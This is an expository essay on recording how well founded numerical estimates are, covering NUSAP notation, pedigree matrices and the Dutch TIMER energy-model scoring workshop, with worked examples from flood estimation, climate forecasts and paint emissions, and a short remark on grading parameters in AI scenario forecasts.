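# Marking how well founded a number is: NUSAP, pedigree matrices, IPCC confidence language and their use in AI scenarios

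## Why an error range does not show how well founded a number is

Scientists commonly publish a number with an error range, such as 40 ± 5, to show how far the true value may lie from the published one. The range does not show how they arrived at the number or what evidence supports it. Several systems record this information. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, devised NUSAP, a notation that gives each number five entries. The pedigree matrix, a table for scoring a number's origins, grew out of NUSAP. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scales of confidence and likelihood.

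### One range, two sources

Suppose an engineer is planning flood defences on two rivers and needs the mean annual flood for each, which is the average of the highest flows recorded each year. On one river, a gauge has recorded 36 yearly peaks. They average 120 cubic metres per second, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a single peak from the average) of 36. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of readings gives a standard error of 36/√36 = 6. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the average, which gives 120 ± 12. The other river has no gauge, so the engineer asks a hydrologist who knows the region. The hydrologist looks at a map and answers "about 120, give or take a tenth". The engineer's planning table now lists 120 ± 12 for both rivers, and the range does not show that only the first figure comes from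 measurements of the river itself.

Anyone with the gauge records can recalculate the gauged river's ± 12, and ten more years of similar readings would narrow it to about ± 11. The hydrologist guessed both the other river's number and its ± 12. No formula links that range to an amount of evidence, a colleague might have said 200, and a few years of gauging could overturn it. Whoever has to build the flood walls would want to know about these differences, but the table doesn't show them.

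Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Estimates from 1979 and 2013 gave it the same range, although the later one rested on much more evidence. *Climate sensitivity* (Gavin 2006) describes how the meteorologist Jule Charney made the earlier estimate, the first modern one. He had two climate models, one giving 2 °C and the other 4 °C. He took the mean, 3 °C, and allowed half a degree of error beyond each model, which made the range 1.5 to 4.5 °C. In 2013 the IPCC gave 1.5 to 4.5 °C again, having lowered the bottom of its previous range from 2 °C (Pearce 2013). According to Carbon Brief, the 1979 range rested on physical intuition and those two early models, while later researchers had many more lines of evidence. One explanation quoted there is that better knowledge of the climate narrowed the range while better knowledge of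 the possible errors widened it, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

An error range can also miss the true value altogether when its support is weak. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes the safety model for Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site where the United States planned to bury nuclear waste. The model had 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeps down through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric atomic bomb tests at the depth of the repository, which meant that water had reached it within decades. By this account, the estimate rose by about four orders of magnitude, to roughly three metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform when it had cracks in it. The range was calculated from that assumption, so calculating it more carefully would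 not have exposed the mistake.

### Value, spread, probability and quality of support

A reader of the engineer's table might want to know four different things about each river.

| | Gauged river | Ungauged river |
|---|---|---|
| Value: the best estimate of the mean annual flood | 120 | 120 |
| Spread: the range of error around that estimate | ± 12 | ± 12 |
| Probability of an outcome: that next year's peak will exceed 156 | about 15%, from the scatter of past peaks | about 15%, in the hydrologist's opinion |
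| Quality of what supports the value | 36 years of records and a standard method | one person's judgement from a map |

Spread and probability are easy to confuse. The ± 12 is the uncertainty in the long-run average, and a longer record would shrink it. Single years vary much more than the average does, and another century of readings would leave the chance of a peak above 156 about the same. But the hydrologist can give a probability as easily as a range, and only the last row of the table differs between the two rivers.

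*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) calls the last row indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the knowledge under a claim. People usually convey it with caveats or a grade. Direct uncertainty is doubt about the fact or number itself, and a range or a probability can express it. The paper's simplest example is a coin that you toss and cover before looking. Your probability for heads is one half. If you then suspect that the person who handed you the coin is a trickster, the coin might have two heads, and your confidence in the "one half" depends on evidence about that person, which is hard to reduce to a number. In a criminal trial, an expert may testify that a DNA match would be 10 million times more likely if the suspect were guilty. How far the jury should rely on that figure depends on the size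 and quality of the DNA database and on whether anyone contaminated the sample.

An estimate can be well founded and still have an error range that leaves the answer unclear. A review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, looked at whether immunotherapy after surgery or radiotherapy helps patients with cancer to live longer. It reported a hazard ratio of 0.94 (a 6% lower risk of dying in a given period), a 95% range of 0.83 to 1.06, and evidence of high quality. Because the range includes 1, which would mean no effect, these good trials left open whether there is a small benefit. Someone who judged the research by its range would think it poor. People make a related mistake with the cancer categories of the International Agency for Research on Cancer. Processed meat and cigarettes share its top category because the evidence that each causes cancer is about equally strong.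 The category does not show how much cancer each one causes, and van der Bles and colleagues report considerable public confusion as a result.

A range can be widened to reflect weak evidence. The hydrologist, with only a map to go on, should arguably have said "120, but anywhere from 40 to 350". Turner and colleagues had experts turn their caveats about weaker medical studies into probability distributions for the likely bias. Adding these to the published ranges widened them and made the disagreements between the studies explicable. Where this is possible, it is probably better than a bare caveat. But the amount of widening is an expert's judgement, so a wide range based on a guess still looks just like a wide range based on a handful of measurements. The method also doesn't work for every doubt. The Yucca Mountain modellers could have widened their range far enough only if they had already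 suspected the cracks.

### Borrowed authority

More information disappears when several numbers go into one calculation. Suppose researchers have measured how fast some quantity is growing, and a forecaster wants to know when it will be large enough to bring about a certain event. Nobody knows how large that is, so the forecaster guesses a threshold and calculates the date from the growth rate and the threshold. The forecaster can also give the date a range by having a computer draw many pairs of rates and thresholds from their own ranges. That range combines the uncertainty in both inputs, but neither the date nor its range shows that researchers measured the rate and the forecaster guessed the threshold.

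Readers who hear that the forecast uses measured data may trust all of it, including the guessed threshold. The threshold then has borrowed authority, meaning the trust a guessed input receives because it appears beside measured ones or because someone has combined it with them. This can happen without bad faith. The forecaster may have written "this is a guess" in a footnote, but other people repeat the date in headlines or use it in their own calculations without the footnote.

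Saltelli and colleagues describe a similar case, a Dutch estimate of leukaemia near power lines. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands found a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living close to overhead lines. The ministry asked the national public health institute, RIVM, how many cases the lines would account for if the association were causal. RIVM combined estimates of the number of homes near the lines with relative risks from pooled international studies and arrived at 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a national total of 110. De Jong and colleagues later identified 35 assumptions in the calculation. A workshop of experts, including some from RIVM, ranked these by their likely influence on the result, and each then received a grade for its pedigree, meaning how it came about and what supports it. The most influential assumptions turned out to have the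 weakest pedigrees.

The assumption ranked first was that the fields from power lines cause leukaemia, which the ministry had stated as an "if". If it is false, the number of extra cases is zero, which is outside the range of 0.4 to 0.5. The workshop also concluded that the most problematic assumptions were made before RIVM's model. They were contained in numbers from other disciplines, such as the relative risks, which look like finished results to a modeller.

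Jeroen van der Sluijs, who co-wrote the Latinorum paper, had written in 1998 of numbers "thrown over the disciplinary fence", whose new users ignore the caveats and take the figures at face value. The Latinorum paper also quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who complained in 1988 of studies that fed the output of one unverified model into another, and the economist John Kay, who described a British scheme for assessing transport projects. The scheme required a value of time for 13 different activities in 2053. Kay said that analysts could leave no cell of the spreadsheet empty, so they "put a finger in the air" if necessary.

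Caveats can disappear inside a single government. Before the invasion of Iraq, British intelligence assessments of the country's weapons contained warnings about the limits of the evidence. Van der Bles and colleagues recount that the Butler Review of 2004 found that the dossier the government published in September 2002 omitted those warnings or did not make them clear enough.

Modellers also have a motive to keep the range around a guess narrow. If the forecaster put a realistic range on the threshold, the predicted date might fall anywhere within a century, and few people would have a use for it. Funtowicz and Ravetz define "garbage in, garbage out" as work in which the uncertainty of the inputs has to stay hidden because the outputs would otherwise become indeterminate.

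Support for a number comes in degrees, and a careful specialist's estimate may deserve more trust than a careless calculation from data. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula whose key parameter, the correlation between defaults, came from historical data. The data covered only a short period when the housing market was rising, so the correlation was far too low for what followed. *Latinorum* treats this as a modelling failure, though one could equally call it a measurement of the wrong thing. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2015) describes the case of Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, the Harvard economists whose work set 90% of gross domestic product as the level of public debt above which growth would suffer. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst traced the finding to a coding error, but only after advocates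 of austerity had used it and governments had acted.

### Post-normal science

Funtowicz and Ravetz developed NUSAP as part of a wider argument about how science should serve policy. They used the term "post-normal science" for settings where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They took "normal" from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who used "normal science" for the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions. Funtowicz (2021) gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which researchers could not be sure how new variants would behave, people disagreed about the worth of intrusive remedies, and governments had to act before either question was settled.

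Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, sort problems by how uncertain the system is and how much is at stake in the decision. Where both are low, standard techniques are enough, and they call this applied science. Where either is moderate, the problem needs the personal judgement of a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer. Post-normal science applies where either is high, and does not replace ordinary science for questions that ordinary science can settle.

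This scheme focuses on quality because people often cannot establish in time whether a claim is true. The forecasts that policymakers need tend to come from computer models that nobody can test before the decision, and Funtowicz and Ravetz observe that the inputs "may simply be guesses collected from experts". They also quote the statistician J. C. Bailar, who found in his experience that random variability, which p-values and confidence limits describe, is small compared with the other uncertainties in the big problems of the day. His examples include the health risks of chemicals and the effect of human activity on global temperature. If Bailar is right, a conventional error range covers the smaller part of the uncertainty on such questions. People can still ask whether a number is good enough for its intended use, which means looking at how it was made, by whom and for what purpose.

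They would also open the checking to an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the issue. Local residents, for example, saw the pattern in the vague symptoms of Lyme disease before the medical profession did. Critics of post-normal science see little new in its theory of knowledge, and some fear that lay reviewers would weaken the empirical method. Someone who accepts both criticisms can still want to know which numbers in a model are guesses.

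An AI scenario is a narrative, usually with dates, of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years and what would follow. Its quantitative supplement, like those to the 2025 scenario AI 2027, sets out the model behind the dates, including the parameters (the model's input values) and their ranges. The same table can list a growth rate from test results and a forecaster's hunch about something nobody has yet observed, both in the same format. A grade beside each parameter might stop readers from trusting the hunch as if it were a measurement, but that depends on whether experts would give the same number the same grade and on what readers do with the grades.

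## The NUSAP notation and its five entries

Funtowicz and Ravetz gave the missing information a fixed place beside the number. They sketched a notation in a 1986 article and a 1987 book chapter, then published the full system in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), where they tried it on radiation hazards, the value of ecosystems and energy technologies. NUSAP stands for the five entries: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. They always appear in that order, so a reader can tell them apart by position, as with the hundreds, tens and units of an ordinary number.

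### Numbers that lose their caveats

Researchers who take a measurement usually have a good idea of how far to trust it. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, observe that researchers have no accepted way to communicate this. That is one reason caveats get lost when other people use a number. Publishing a standard deviation does not solve this problem, because standard statistics generally takes a probability distribution as given and does not address how well it is known.

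A number's digits can also imply more precision than the evidence supports. Ordinary arithmetic gives 1,000,000 + 5 = 1,000,005, which is correct if someone has counted the million one by one. If the million is a rough figure, the final 5 is meaningless and the sensible answer is 1,000,000. The confusion arises because a zero can be either a known digit or a placeholder.

*Indicators*, Funtowicz and Ravetz's paper on the statistics governments use to follow trends, describes a worse case from Michael Thompson's work on deforestation in the Himalayas. Official estimates of how much firewood each person burned differed by a factor of 67. Any one of them, printed alone to two or three digits, would have looked like an ordinary statistic. Thompson did find that everyone agreed the problem was serious, and Funtowicz and Ravetz think the word "serious" was more useful to policymakers than the precise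 figures.

A scientist who tells a minister that a plant has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident has to decide how to qualify the figure. If the scientist writes out all the qualifications it needs, the minister will find the text tedious and hard to follow. If the scientist leaves them out, or reduces them to an error range, critics can complain that the evidence does not justify such certainty. Costanza and colleagues wanted a code for these qualifications that was short enough to stay attached to the number.

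### Numeral, unit and spread

The numeral is the number itself, supplied by whoever made the estimate. In their chapter *The NUSAP Categories* (1990), Funtowicz and Ravetz describe it as the most quantitative of the five entries and the one that does most to define the whole expression. It need not be an ordinary number. The catalogue of uncertainty tools from PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, gives the example of "a million", which means something less precise than a number between 999,999 and 1,000,001 and can be entered as a phrase.

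The unit entry can hold more than "dollars" or "degrees". A sum of money needs a date, since prices change, and a forecast needs the year it refers to. Costanza and colleagues also think the scale of a unit has meaning. One gigawatt equals a million kilowatts, but people use the two units for very different physical and accounting operations. Giving a national total in kilowatts would suggest that someone had added up the power of individual appliances, such as heaters.

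The spread can be written as ±, a percentage or a factor. Researchers with plenty of readings can calculate it by ordinary statistics. Those using a model can vary its inputs or run it many times with randomly drawn inputs, though they may have to ask experts for the input ranges. Large percentages are deceptive because the top of the range is twice the bottom at ±33%, three times at ±50% and five times at ±67%. For anything wider, Costanza and colleagues recommend writing the factor, such as F10 for a tenfold range.

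These three entries must be consistent with one another. A numeral of 3.05 with a spread of ±50% would be inconsistent, because the spread makes the last two digits meaningless. Scientists who are careful with significant figures already follow this convention, so the first half of NUSAP adds little that is new.

### Assessment and pedigree

Costanza and colleagues separate spread from reliability with the example of a marksman whose faulty sight puts every shot in a tight cluster well away from the bullseye. Researchers can measure how tightly their readings cluster, but they seldom know the true value, so they have to judge from experience of the method how close the readings are to it.

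The assessment entry records this overall judgement of reliability. Engineers already make such a judgement when they call a safety estimate "conservative by a factor of n", as do scenario writers when they call their scenarios "optimistic" or "pessimistic". Some laboratories print two ± terms after a result, the first for random error and the second for systematic error, which they estimate from the past record of that kind of measurement. PBL's catalogue treats the second term as an assessment, and warns that people can estimate it well only in retrospect, when it may surprise them.

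Costanza and colleagues prefer to state a number's reliability directly, in a separate entry, rather than as a probability. An expert who gives a range of probabilities for an input still has to describe how good that opinion is. Within probability theory, the only way to do this is to put a second probability distribution over the first, and they find it hard to give that second distribution a straightforward meaning.

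Experts, usually several, assign the pedigree by scoring different aspects of how the number was produced. They use a table that describes each level from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong). The scores might cover the theory behind the number, the data that went into it and how other scientists have received it.

The pedigree therefore describes how the number was produced, while the assessment is a judgement of whether to rely on it, which can depend on its intended use. The gauged river's average flood of 120 cubic metres per second is based on 36 years of records whoever uses it, but an engineer might judge it reliable enough for designing a footbridge and not for a nuclear power station.

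Funtowicz and Ravetz connect the last three entries to three kinds of uncertainty. Spread expresses inexactness, assessment expresses unreliability, and pedigree marks the border of ignorance, meaning the gaps in knowledge that the other two do not cover. Nobody can list what they do not know, and Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that even accepted physical constants have changed in ways nobody could have predicted. But scientists can record which kinds of support a number lacks. If they write that an estimate came from a computational model, as weather forecasts do, they admit that no adequate model built from established theory was available. If they write that the data came from calculation, they admit that nobody took enough direct readings.

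A pedigree gives only limited information about what is unknown. A poor pedigree for the water seepage rate at Yucca Mountain might have shown readers that the figure depended on untested assumptions about the rock, but it would not have revealed the cracks.

### A warming forecast in full NUSAP form

Funtowicz and Ravetz took their example from a dispute in the journal *Nature*. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, had used a computer model to forecast that the average temperature of the earth would rise by between 1.6 and 4.5 °C over the next 40 years. In 1987 John Maddox criticised the forecast in an article called "Half-truths make sense (almost)", and described the reliance on a computer model as a "cop-out". Funtowicz and Ravetz rewrote the forecast like this:

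3 : °C, 2030 : ±50% : Low : (2, 2, 3, 1)

The first three entries come from the forecast. Half of 3 is 1.5, so the range becomes 1.5 to 4.5 °C, which they consider close enough to the original. They also think it is more faithful to the science, presumably because nobody could distinguish a lower limit of 1.6 from one of 1.5.

The four pedigree scores are for theory, data, acceptance by peers and consensus in the field. Theory gets 2 because severe uncertainties remained about how carbon dioxide affects temperature, over both millions of years and days, so the best available tool was a computational model. The data also get 2 because they were better than educated guesses but mostly calculated rather than measured. Acceptance by peers gets 3 because Maddox had attacked the policy conclusions, not the number. Consensus gets 1 because the field was still very new. Funtowicz and Ravetz argue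 that even competing schools of thought would have required realistic models based on theory, which did not yet exist.

They based the assessment on how much the forecast would help someone making a decision. They chose "Low" because they thought it would help very little, even if the number were less uncertain, when so little was known about what governments could do in response.

Costanza and colleagues scored the same forecast on three aspects, (2, 2, 2), and calculated the assessment by dividing the total by the maximum, which gives 6/12 = 0.5. Later users call this average the number's strength. The original four scores also average 0.5 (8 out of 16), yet the assessment there was "Low", so the two papers mean different things by the fourth entry. A separate judgement about use adds something that the pedigree lacks, whereas an average of the pedigree scores is only a convenient summary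 of them. It is also easy to read too much into the average, which Costanza and colleagues describe as a suggestive index and "not a measured quantity".

Suppose a later group of scientists makes the same forecast, with the same range, from better science. Only the pedigree changes, and the "low" rating can stay because it describes how useful the forecast is, and governments know no more about remedies than before.

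| Aspect | The 1980s forecast | The imagined later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2: computational model | 3: model based on theory |
| Data | 2: calculated data | 3: historical or field data |
| Acceptance by peers | 3: high | 3: high |
| Consensus in the field | 1: embryonic field | 3: all but rebels |

The string now ends in (3, 3, 3, 3), but "3 °C ± 50%" is the same in both forecasts. The pedigree shows that the later range rests on a theory of how the warming happens and on observations of the real climate, so a coastal town could reasonably treat 4.5 °C as a high case to plan for. The 1980s upper limit is much less secure, because another model might have given a different limit and there was no accepted theory to decide between them. Someone with that forecast might do better to pay for research first, and Funtowicz and Ravetz suggest that a policymaker could well call for more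 work on practical remedies. If somebody had made up the 3 °C, the string would end in (0, 0, 0, 0), and its spread could still be ±50%.

The pedigree does not show which way the number is likely to be wrong, or by how much. A pedigree of (2, 2, 3, 1) is a reason for caution, but a planner cannot use it to work out how far above 4.5 °C to prepare for.

### The Dutch environmental agency and other users

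Official use of NUSAP began in the Netherlands after a scandal. PBL's *Guide for Uncertainty Communication* traces the Dutch debate about the reliability of models and data to the "De Kwaadsteniet affair" of 1999. In 2003 the agency, now called PBL, was still part of RIVM, the public health institute that produced the power-line estimate. Petersen, Cath and colleagues (2011) write in *Post-Normal Science in Practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency* that the agency responded to the affair by developing guidance on uncertainty, with advice from the originators of post-normal science, and introduced it in 2003. They say the agency moved "unwittingly" from a technocratic style of advice towards a post-normal one. Several of them worked at the agency or helped write the guidance, so this is an insiders' account.

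Funtowicz and Ravetz co-wrote the detailed volume, van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2003), *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication*. It lists NUSAP as one method among several, beside sensitivity analysis (testing how much a result changes when an input does) and checklists. It also asks analysts to fill in a table of the uncertainties in a study. The table adapts an existing design, with an added column for recording how well founded each piece of information is. Van der Sluijs and colleagues cautioned against using the guidance so rigidly that it gave "a false sense of security". Adopting the guidance was a looser commitment than requiring five entries for every published number.

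The second edition, *Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (Petersen, Janssen and colleagues, 2013), is lighter still. It merges two earlier volumes into a short checklist and a questionnaire. On one checklist item, the team ticks "mostly", "partly" or "hardly" to show how far it has worked out the quality of knowledge the study requires, the quality it has and the size of the gap. The series still includes the catalogue of tools, which explains NUSAP in full.

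Outside the agency, NUSAP spread more among researchers than among institutions. PBL lists half a dozen case studies, the latest from 2004. They cover subjects such as village ecosystems in China, Dutch emissions of air pollutants, a scenario of global carbon dioxide emissions, and the hidden costs of fuels, the last in a 1994 report for the US Department of Energy. Jeroen van der Sluijs co-wrote three of the studies. PBL also names 18 experts in the method, half of them in the Netherlands. Other researchers have since applied NUSAP to microbes in food, rainfall statistics and local climate impacts, and the European Food Safety Authority published a case study using it in 2015. This is a respectable record for a specialist method, but NUSAP is still used far less widely than error bars.

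### The objection that five entries are too many

A reader can understand "3 °C" at a glance, but "3 : °C, 2030 : ±50% : Low : (2, 2, 3, 1)" has to be decoded. A table with forty such strings would be hard for a specialist to read and probably useless to a minister. In their 1993 article, however, Funtowicz and Ravetz presented NUSAP as a way for both scientists and lay reviewers to discuss uncertainty.

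Costanza and colleagues reply that the full form is a general framework, and writers can leave out any entries the reader does not need. When a table compares similar numbers, some entries will be redundant. They think the numeral and the assessment are enough for many policymakers. An intermediate form, such as "5 g/s ± 2, [0.6]", differs from ordinary scientific notation only by the grade in brackets. The long form is for occasions when the extra detail justifies the length. Elsewhere, Funtowicz and Ravetz defend coarse scores by pointing to the Apgar index, with which doctors rate a newborn baby from 0 to 2 on each of five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, and add up the points. The index is crude, but it gives doctors an immediate idea of the baby's condition.

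This seems to serve the reader well. With (120, High) for one river and (120, Low) for the other, the engineer would at least know where to install a gauge. But the shortest form leaves out the spread, which the engineer needs to decide how high to build. It also leaves out the pedigree, so anyone who doubts the "Low" cannot see the reasons for it unless the author has published the full entry elsewhere.

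Most of the work, though, falls on the people who supply the entries, and leaving some entries out of the printed table does not reduce it. Someone can write "Low" in a second, but the reviewers of the Dutch power-line estimate had to hold a workshop of experts to give grades that others could check.

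## Scoring a number's origins with a pedigree matrix

A pedigree matrix defines each score in advance, because scores are useful only if experts mean the same thing by them. Each column covers one criterion, such as the data behind the number, and each row describes a level from 0 to 4. For each criterion, an expert picks the description that best fits the number and records its score.

Funtowicz and Ravetz designed their original matrix for research findings such as the warming forecast, but a computer model also contains many inputs that nobody has published as findings. In *Uncertainty management in complex models*, Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002) scored the inputs of an energy model called TIMER. The model belongs to RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, and had contributed to the IPCC's emission scenarios. This was the first trial of NUSAP on a model of that complexity.

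### Five criteria for a parameter

The researchers scored each parameter against this matrix:

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Theoretical understanding | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Large sample of direct measurements | Well-established theory | Best available practice | Comparison with independent measurements of the same variable |
| 3 | Good fit or measure | Small sample of direct measurements | Accepted theory, but partial | Reliable and commonly accepted | Comparison with independent measurements of a closely related variable |
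| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Partial theory, limited consensus on its reliability | Acceptable, limited consensus on its reliability | Comparison with measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary theory | Preliminary, of unknown reliability | Weak or indirect |
| 0 | Not clearly related | Crude speculation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

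"Proxy" covers how closely the quantity measured matches the one the model needs. A modeller who needs annual paint use but has only sales figures is using sales as a proxy. "Method" covers how people collected and processed the data, by the standards of their field. "Validation" covers whether anyone has checked the result against other measurements. Each column is scored separately, so a carefully run survey of the wrong quantity can score 4 for method and 1 for proxy.

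The parameter matrix keeps the theory and data columns of Funtowicz and Ravetz's matrix for research, but replaces the two about other scientists' opinions with three about how people made and checked the number. The new columns probably suit model inputs better, since few inputs are well known enough to have a reputation. The parameter matrix also scores guesses slightly higher. In the data column, an expert guess scores 0 in the original matrix, while an educated guess scores 1 in the parameter matrix and only crude speculation scores 0.

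Researchers adjust the criteria to the subject. A study of solvent vapour from paint used the same matrix without the column for theory. Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues explain in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment* that they added this column for TIMER because the theory of how energy systems change was at an early stage. *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2005) recommends using any such matrix with some flexibility, since a single phrase cannot cover everything an expert might consider.

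### Choosing which parameters to score

TIMER has about 300 inputs. Scoring all of them on five criteria would have taken about 1,500 judgements from each expert, so the researchers first ran a sensitivity analysis to find the inputs that most affect the model's projection of carbon dioxide emissions.

The simplest way to do this is to change one input, leave the rest at their defaults and see how much the result changes. But in a model like TIMER, the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, a faster fall in the cost of solar power might barely affect emissions when gas is cheap but affect them a lot when it is expensive. The researchers therefore used a method that M. D. Morris published in 1991. A computer picks a starting combination of inputs, changes one of them by a step, reruns the model and records how much the result changed. It does the same for each of the other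 inputs in turn, then repeats the process from other starting combinations. An input with a large average effect is influential. If its effect varies a lot between starting points, it probably interacts with other inputs.

The researchers varied every parameter from 0.5 to 1.5 times its default value. About a third of the parameters had a substantial effect on projected emissions, and many of these effects depended on the values of other parameters. The most influential included population, economic activity, the size and cost of fossil fuel resources, and how fast technologies get cheaper and energy use becomes more efficient.

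Giving every parameter the same range, though convenient, ignores how uncertain each one is. An input known to within 5% gets the same ±50% range as one that could be off by a factor of three. The analysis therefore measures how much the model responds to an input but gives little information about how wrong the input is likely to be.

The researchers kept the parameters that the analysis had picked out and added some that a TIMER modeller had called key uncertainties in an interview, for a total of 39. Many were alike, so the researchers grouped them into 18 clusters.

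### The scoring workshop

Nineteen experts in energy economics, energy systems analysis and uncertainty assessment met in Loosdrecht, in the Netherlands, on 12 and 13 June 2001. After introductory lectures, they split into three groups of about six, each with a balance of expertise. Every participant received 18 cards, one for each cluster of parameters. Each card defined the parameters, explained the ideas behind them and had spaces for the scores.

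The groups took one card at a time. A moderator led a discussion of the strengths and weaknesses of what was known about the parameter, then each expert filled in the card individually. The experts also scored value-ladenness, meaning how far someone's preferences, optimism or political considerations had influenced the estimate. The researchers did not want each group to agree on a score. Van der Sluijs and colleagues, writing about a similar workshop, say that discussion helps experts correct each other's blind spots, but that disagreement between them is a relevant part of the uncertainty.

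In a survey after the exercise, 62% of the participants who replied called it useful and 38% very useful, and all of them wanted more workshops of this type. These replies are weak evidence that the experts' scores were right.

### Kite diagrams and agreement between scorers

The researchers drew kite diagrams to show a group's scores without averaging them. A kite diagram is a polygon with one corner for each criterion and a scale running from 0 at the centre to 4 at the corners. The green area extends from the centre to the lowest score anyone gave on each criterion, the amber area continues to the highest score, and the rest is red. A large green area means that even the harshest expert thought the parameter well founded, and a wide amber band means that the experts disagreed.

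Suppose six experts score a parameter's method as 0, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. On that axis, amber runs from 0 to 3 and red from 3 to 4. There is no green, because one expert gave a 0. For such cases, the researchers added a light green area that shows how far the green would extend without the outlier. In this example, it would reach 2.

The three groups agreed reasonably well on some parameters and disagreed considerably on others. Experts also tended to agree more with members of their own group than with the other groups. Van der Sluijs and colleagues say this difference was sometimes large, though they give no figure, and they attribute it to the discussions. This matters when interpreting scores from a single workshop, because experts who have just discussed a parameter together do not judge it independently. Six people in one group might all score it 2 while six in another would all have scored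 it 3, and the narrow amber band would not show that disagreement.

Discussion did not always produce agreement. Experts in all three groups disagreed strongly about how value-laden the estimate of the world's initial gas resources was. Experts from the core of the field and those who had rated their own competence highly also disagreed with one another about such parameters, which suggests that the cause was not simply that some experts knew too little about gas. The researchers conclude that large disagreements like this reflect ignorance about what supports the parameter.

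### From scores to the diagnostic diagram

A kite diagram shows one parameter at a time. To compare parameters, the researchers used strength, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation is easiest to follow in the paint study, which used four criteria. The Netherlands estimates each year how much solvent vapour escapes from paint, and these are the scores for four of the inputs:

| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength |
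|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National sales of do-it-yourself paint | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Volume of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| National sales of paint for industry | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Solvent content of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

The scores for the solvent content add up to 4.5 out of 16, or 0.28, which rounds to 0.3. This input was an assumption about the average percentage of solvent in imported paint. The study put total emissions for 1998 at 52,000 tonnes ± 15%, a range that does not show that this input was much weaker than the sales statistics.

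A weak input matters only if it affects the result, so the researchers plotted sensitivity against strength in a diagnostic diagram. Sensitivity is on the vertical axis, and strength is on the horizontal axis, reversed so that the weakest parameters are on the right. The top right corner is the "danger zone", where influential parameters have poor support. In the paint study, the most problematic input was the solvent content of imported paint.

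The weak support for a parameter at the bottom right has no immediate consequence, because the parameter hardly affects the result. A parameter at the top left has strong support and a large effect. Its spread may make the result very uncertain, but van der Sluijs and colleagues argue that this uncertainty comes from the real system, not from poor knowledge of it. Better research would not remove it, just as a longer record would not make next year's flood on the gauged river more predictable.

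In the TIMER diagram, three parameters were close to the danger zone:

- **Structural change** is the shift in the make-up of an economy, for example from heavy industry to services, which alters how much energy it needs. Energy models represent it in a highly idealised way, with little theory or data behind it and not much validation.
- **The population scenario** affects emissions through the demand for energy. Its theory, data and method scored slightly better on average than those of structural change, but its strength was still only moderate.
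- **Autonomous energy efficiency improvement** is the rate at which energy use becomes more efficient without a rise in prices. The theory behind it is fairly weak, and there is little data to check it against. The experts' scores for its strength ranged from weak to moderate.

These results are plausible, but the diagram did not separate the parameters well. Most of the average strengths were between 0.3 and 0.6, and the researchers acknowledge that this gave the scale relatively weak power to tell parameters apart. They suggest that discussion had brought scores together within groups, that averaging had cancelled out differences between groups, and that participants may have seen the theory of the whole field as about equally well developed. Because the strengths were so close, sensitivity probably did most to determine which parameters stood out. A modeller could have found the influential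 parameters from the Morris analysis without a workshop, though the workshop did provide reasons for distrusting them.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues say that the diagram has no strictly safe zone either, because the sensitivity of a weak parameter is itself doubtful. When little theory or data supports a parameter, modellers have probably represented it poorly, and a better representation might affect the result more. Their example is a nuclear fuel depletion parameter with moderate sensitivity and a strength between almost nothing and weak. With more knowledge, it could move up into the danger zone or down away from it.

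### What equal weighting hides

Strength gives each criterion the same weight. In the paint table, do-it-yourself sales and import volume both score 13 out of 16 and so have the same strength, although the first has better validation and the second has better data. Sales of paint for industry have a fairly good strength of 0.7 with almost no validation. A reader who needs to know whether that figure was ever checked has to look at the individual scores.

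Some criteria can also give a guess points that it hasn't earned. Suppose experts score the flood estimates for the engineer's two rivers, one from gauge records and the other from a hydrologist with a map:

| | Proxy | Empirical basis | Theoretical understanding | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauged river | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Ungauged river | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

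Both numbers represent exactly the quantity the engineer needs, and hydrologists understand how floods form equally well on either river, so the scores for proxy and theory are the same. A number picked at random would also get those seven points and have a strength of 0.35. A strength of 0.45 therefore looks like middling support, even though the number is one person's opinion. An expert could avoid this by scoring theory according to how much the estimator had used it, but the wording of the matrix doesn't specify whether to do so.

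Averaging the scores also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, though the descriptions don't make them equal. This matters more when analysts convert the scores into error ranges, as some do, than when they use them only to decide what to examine first.

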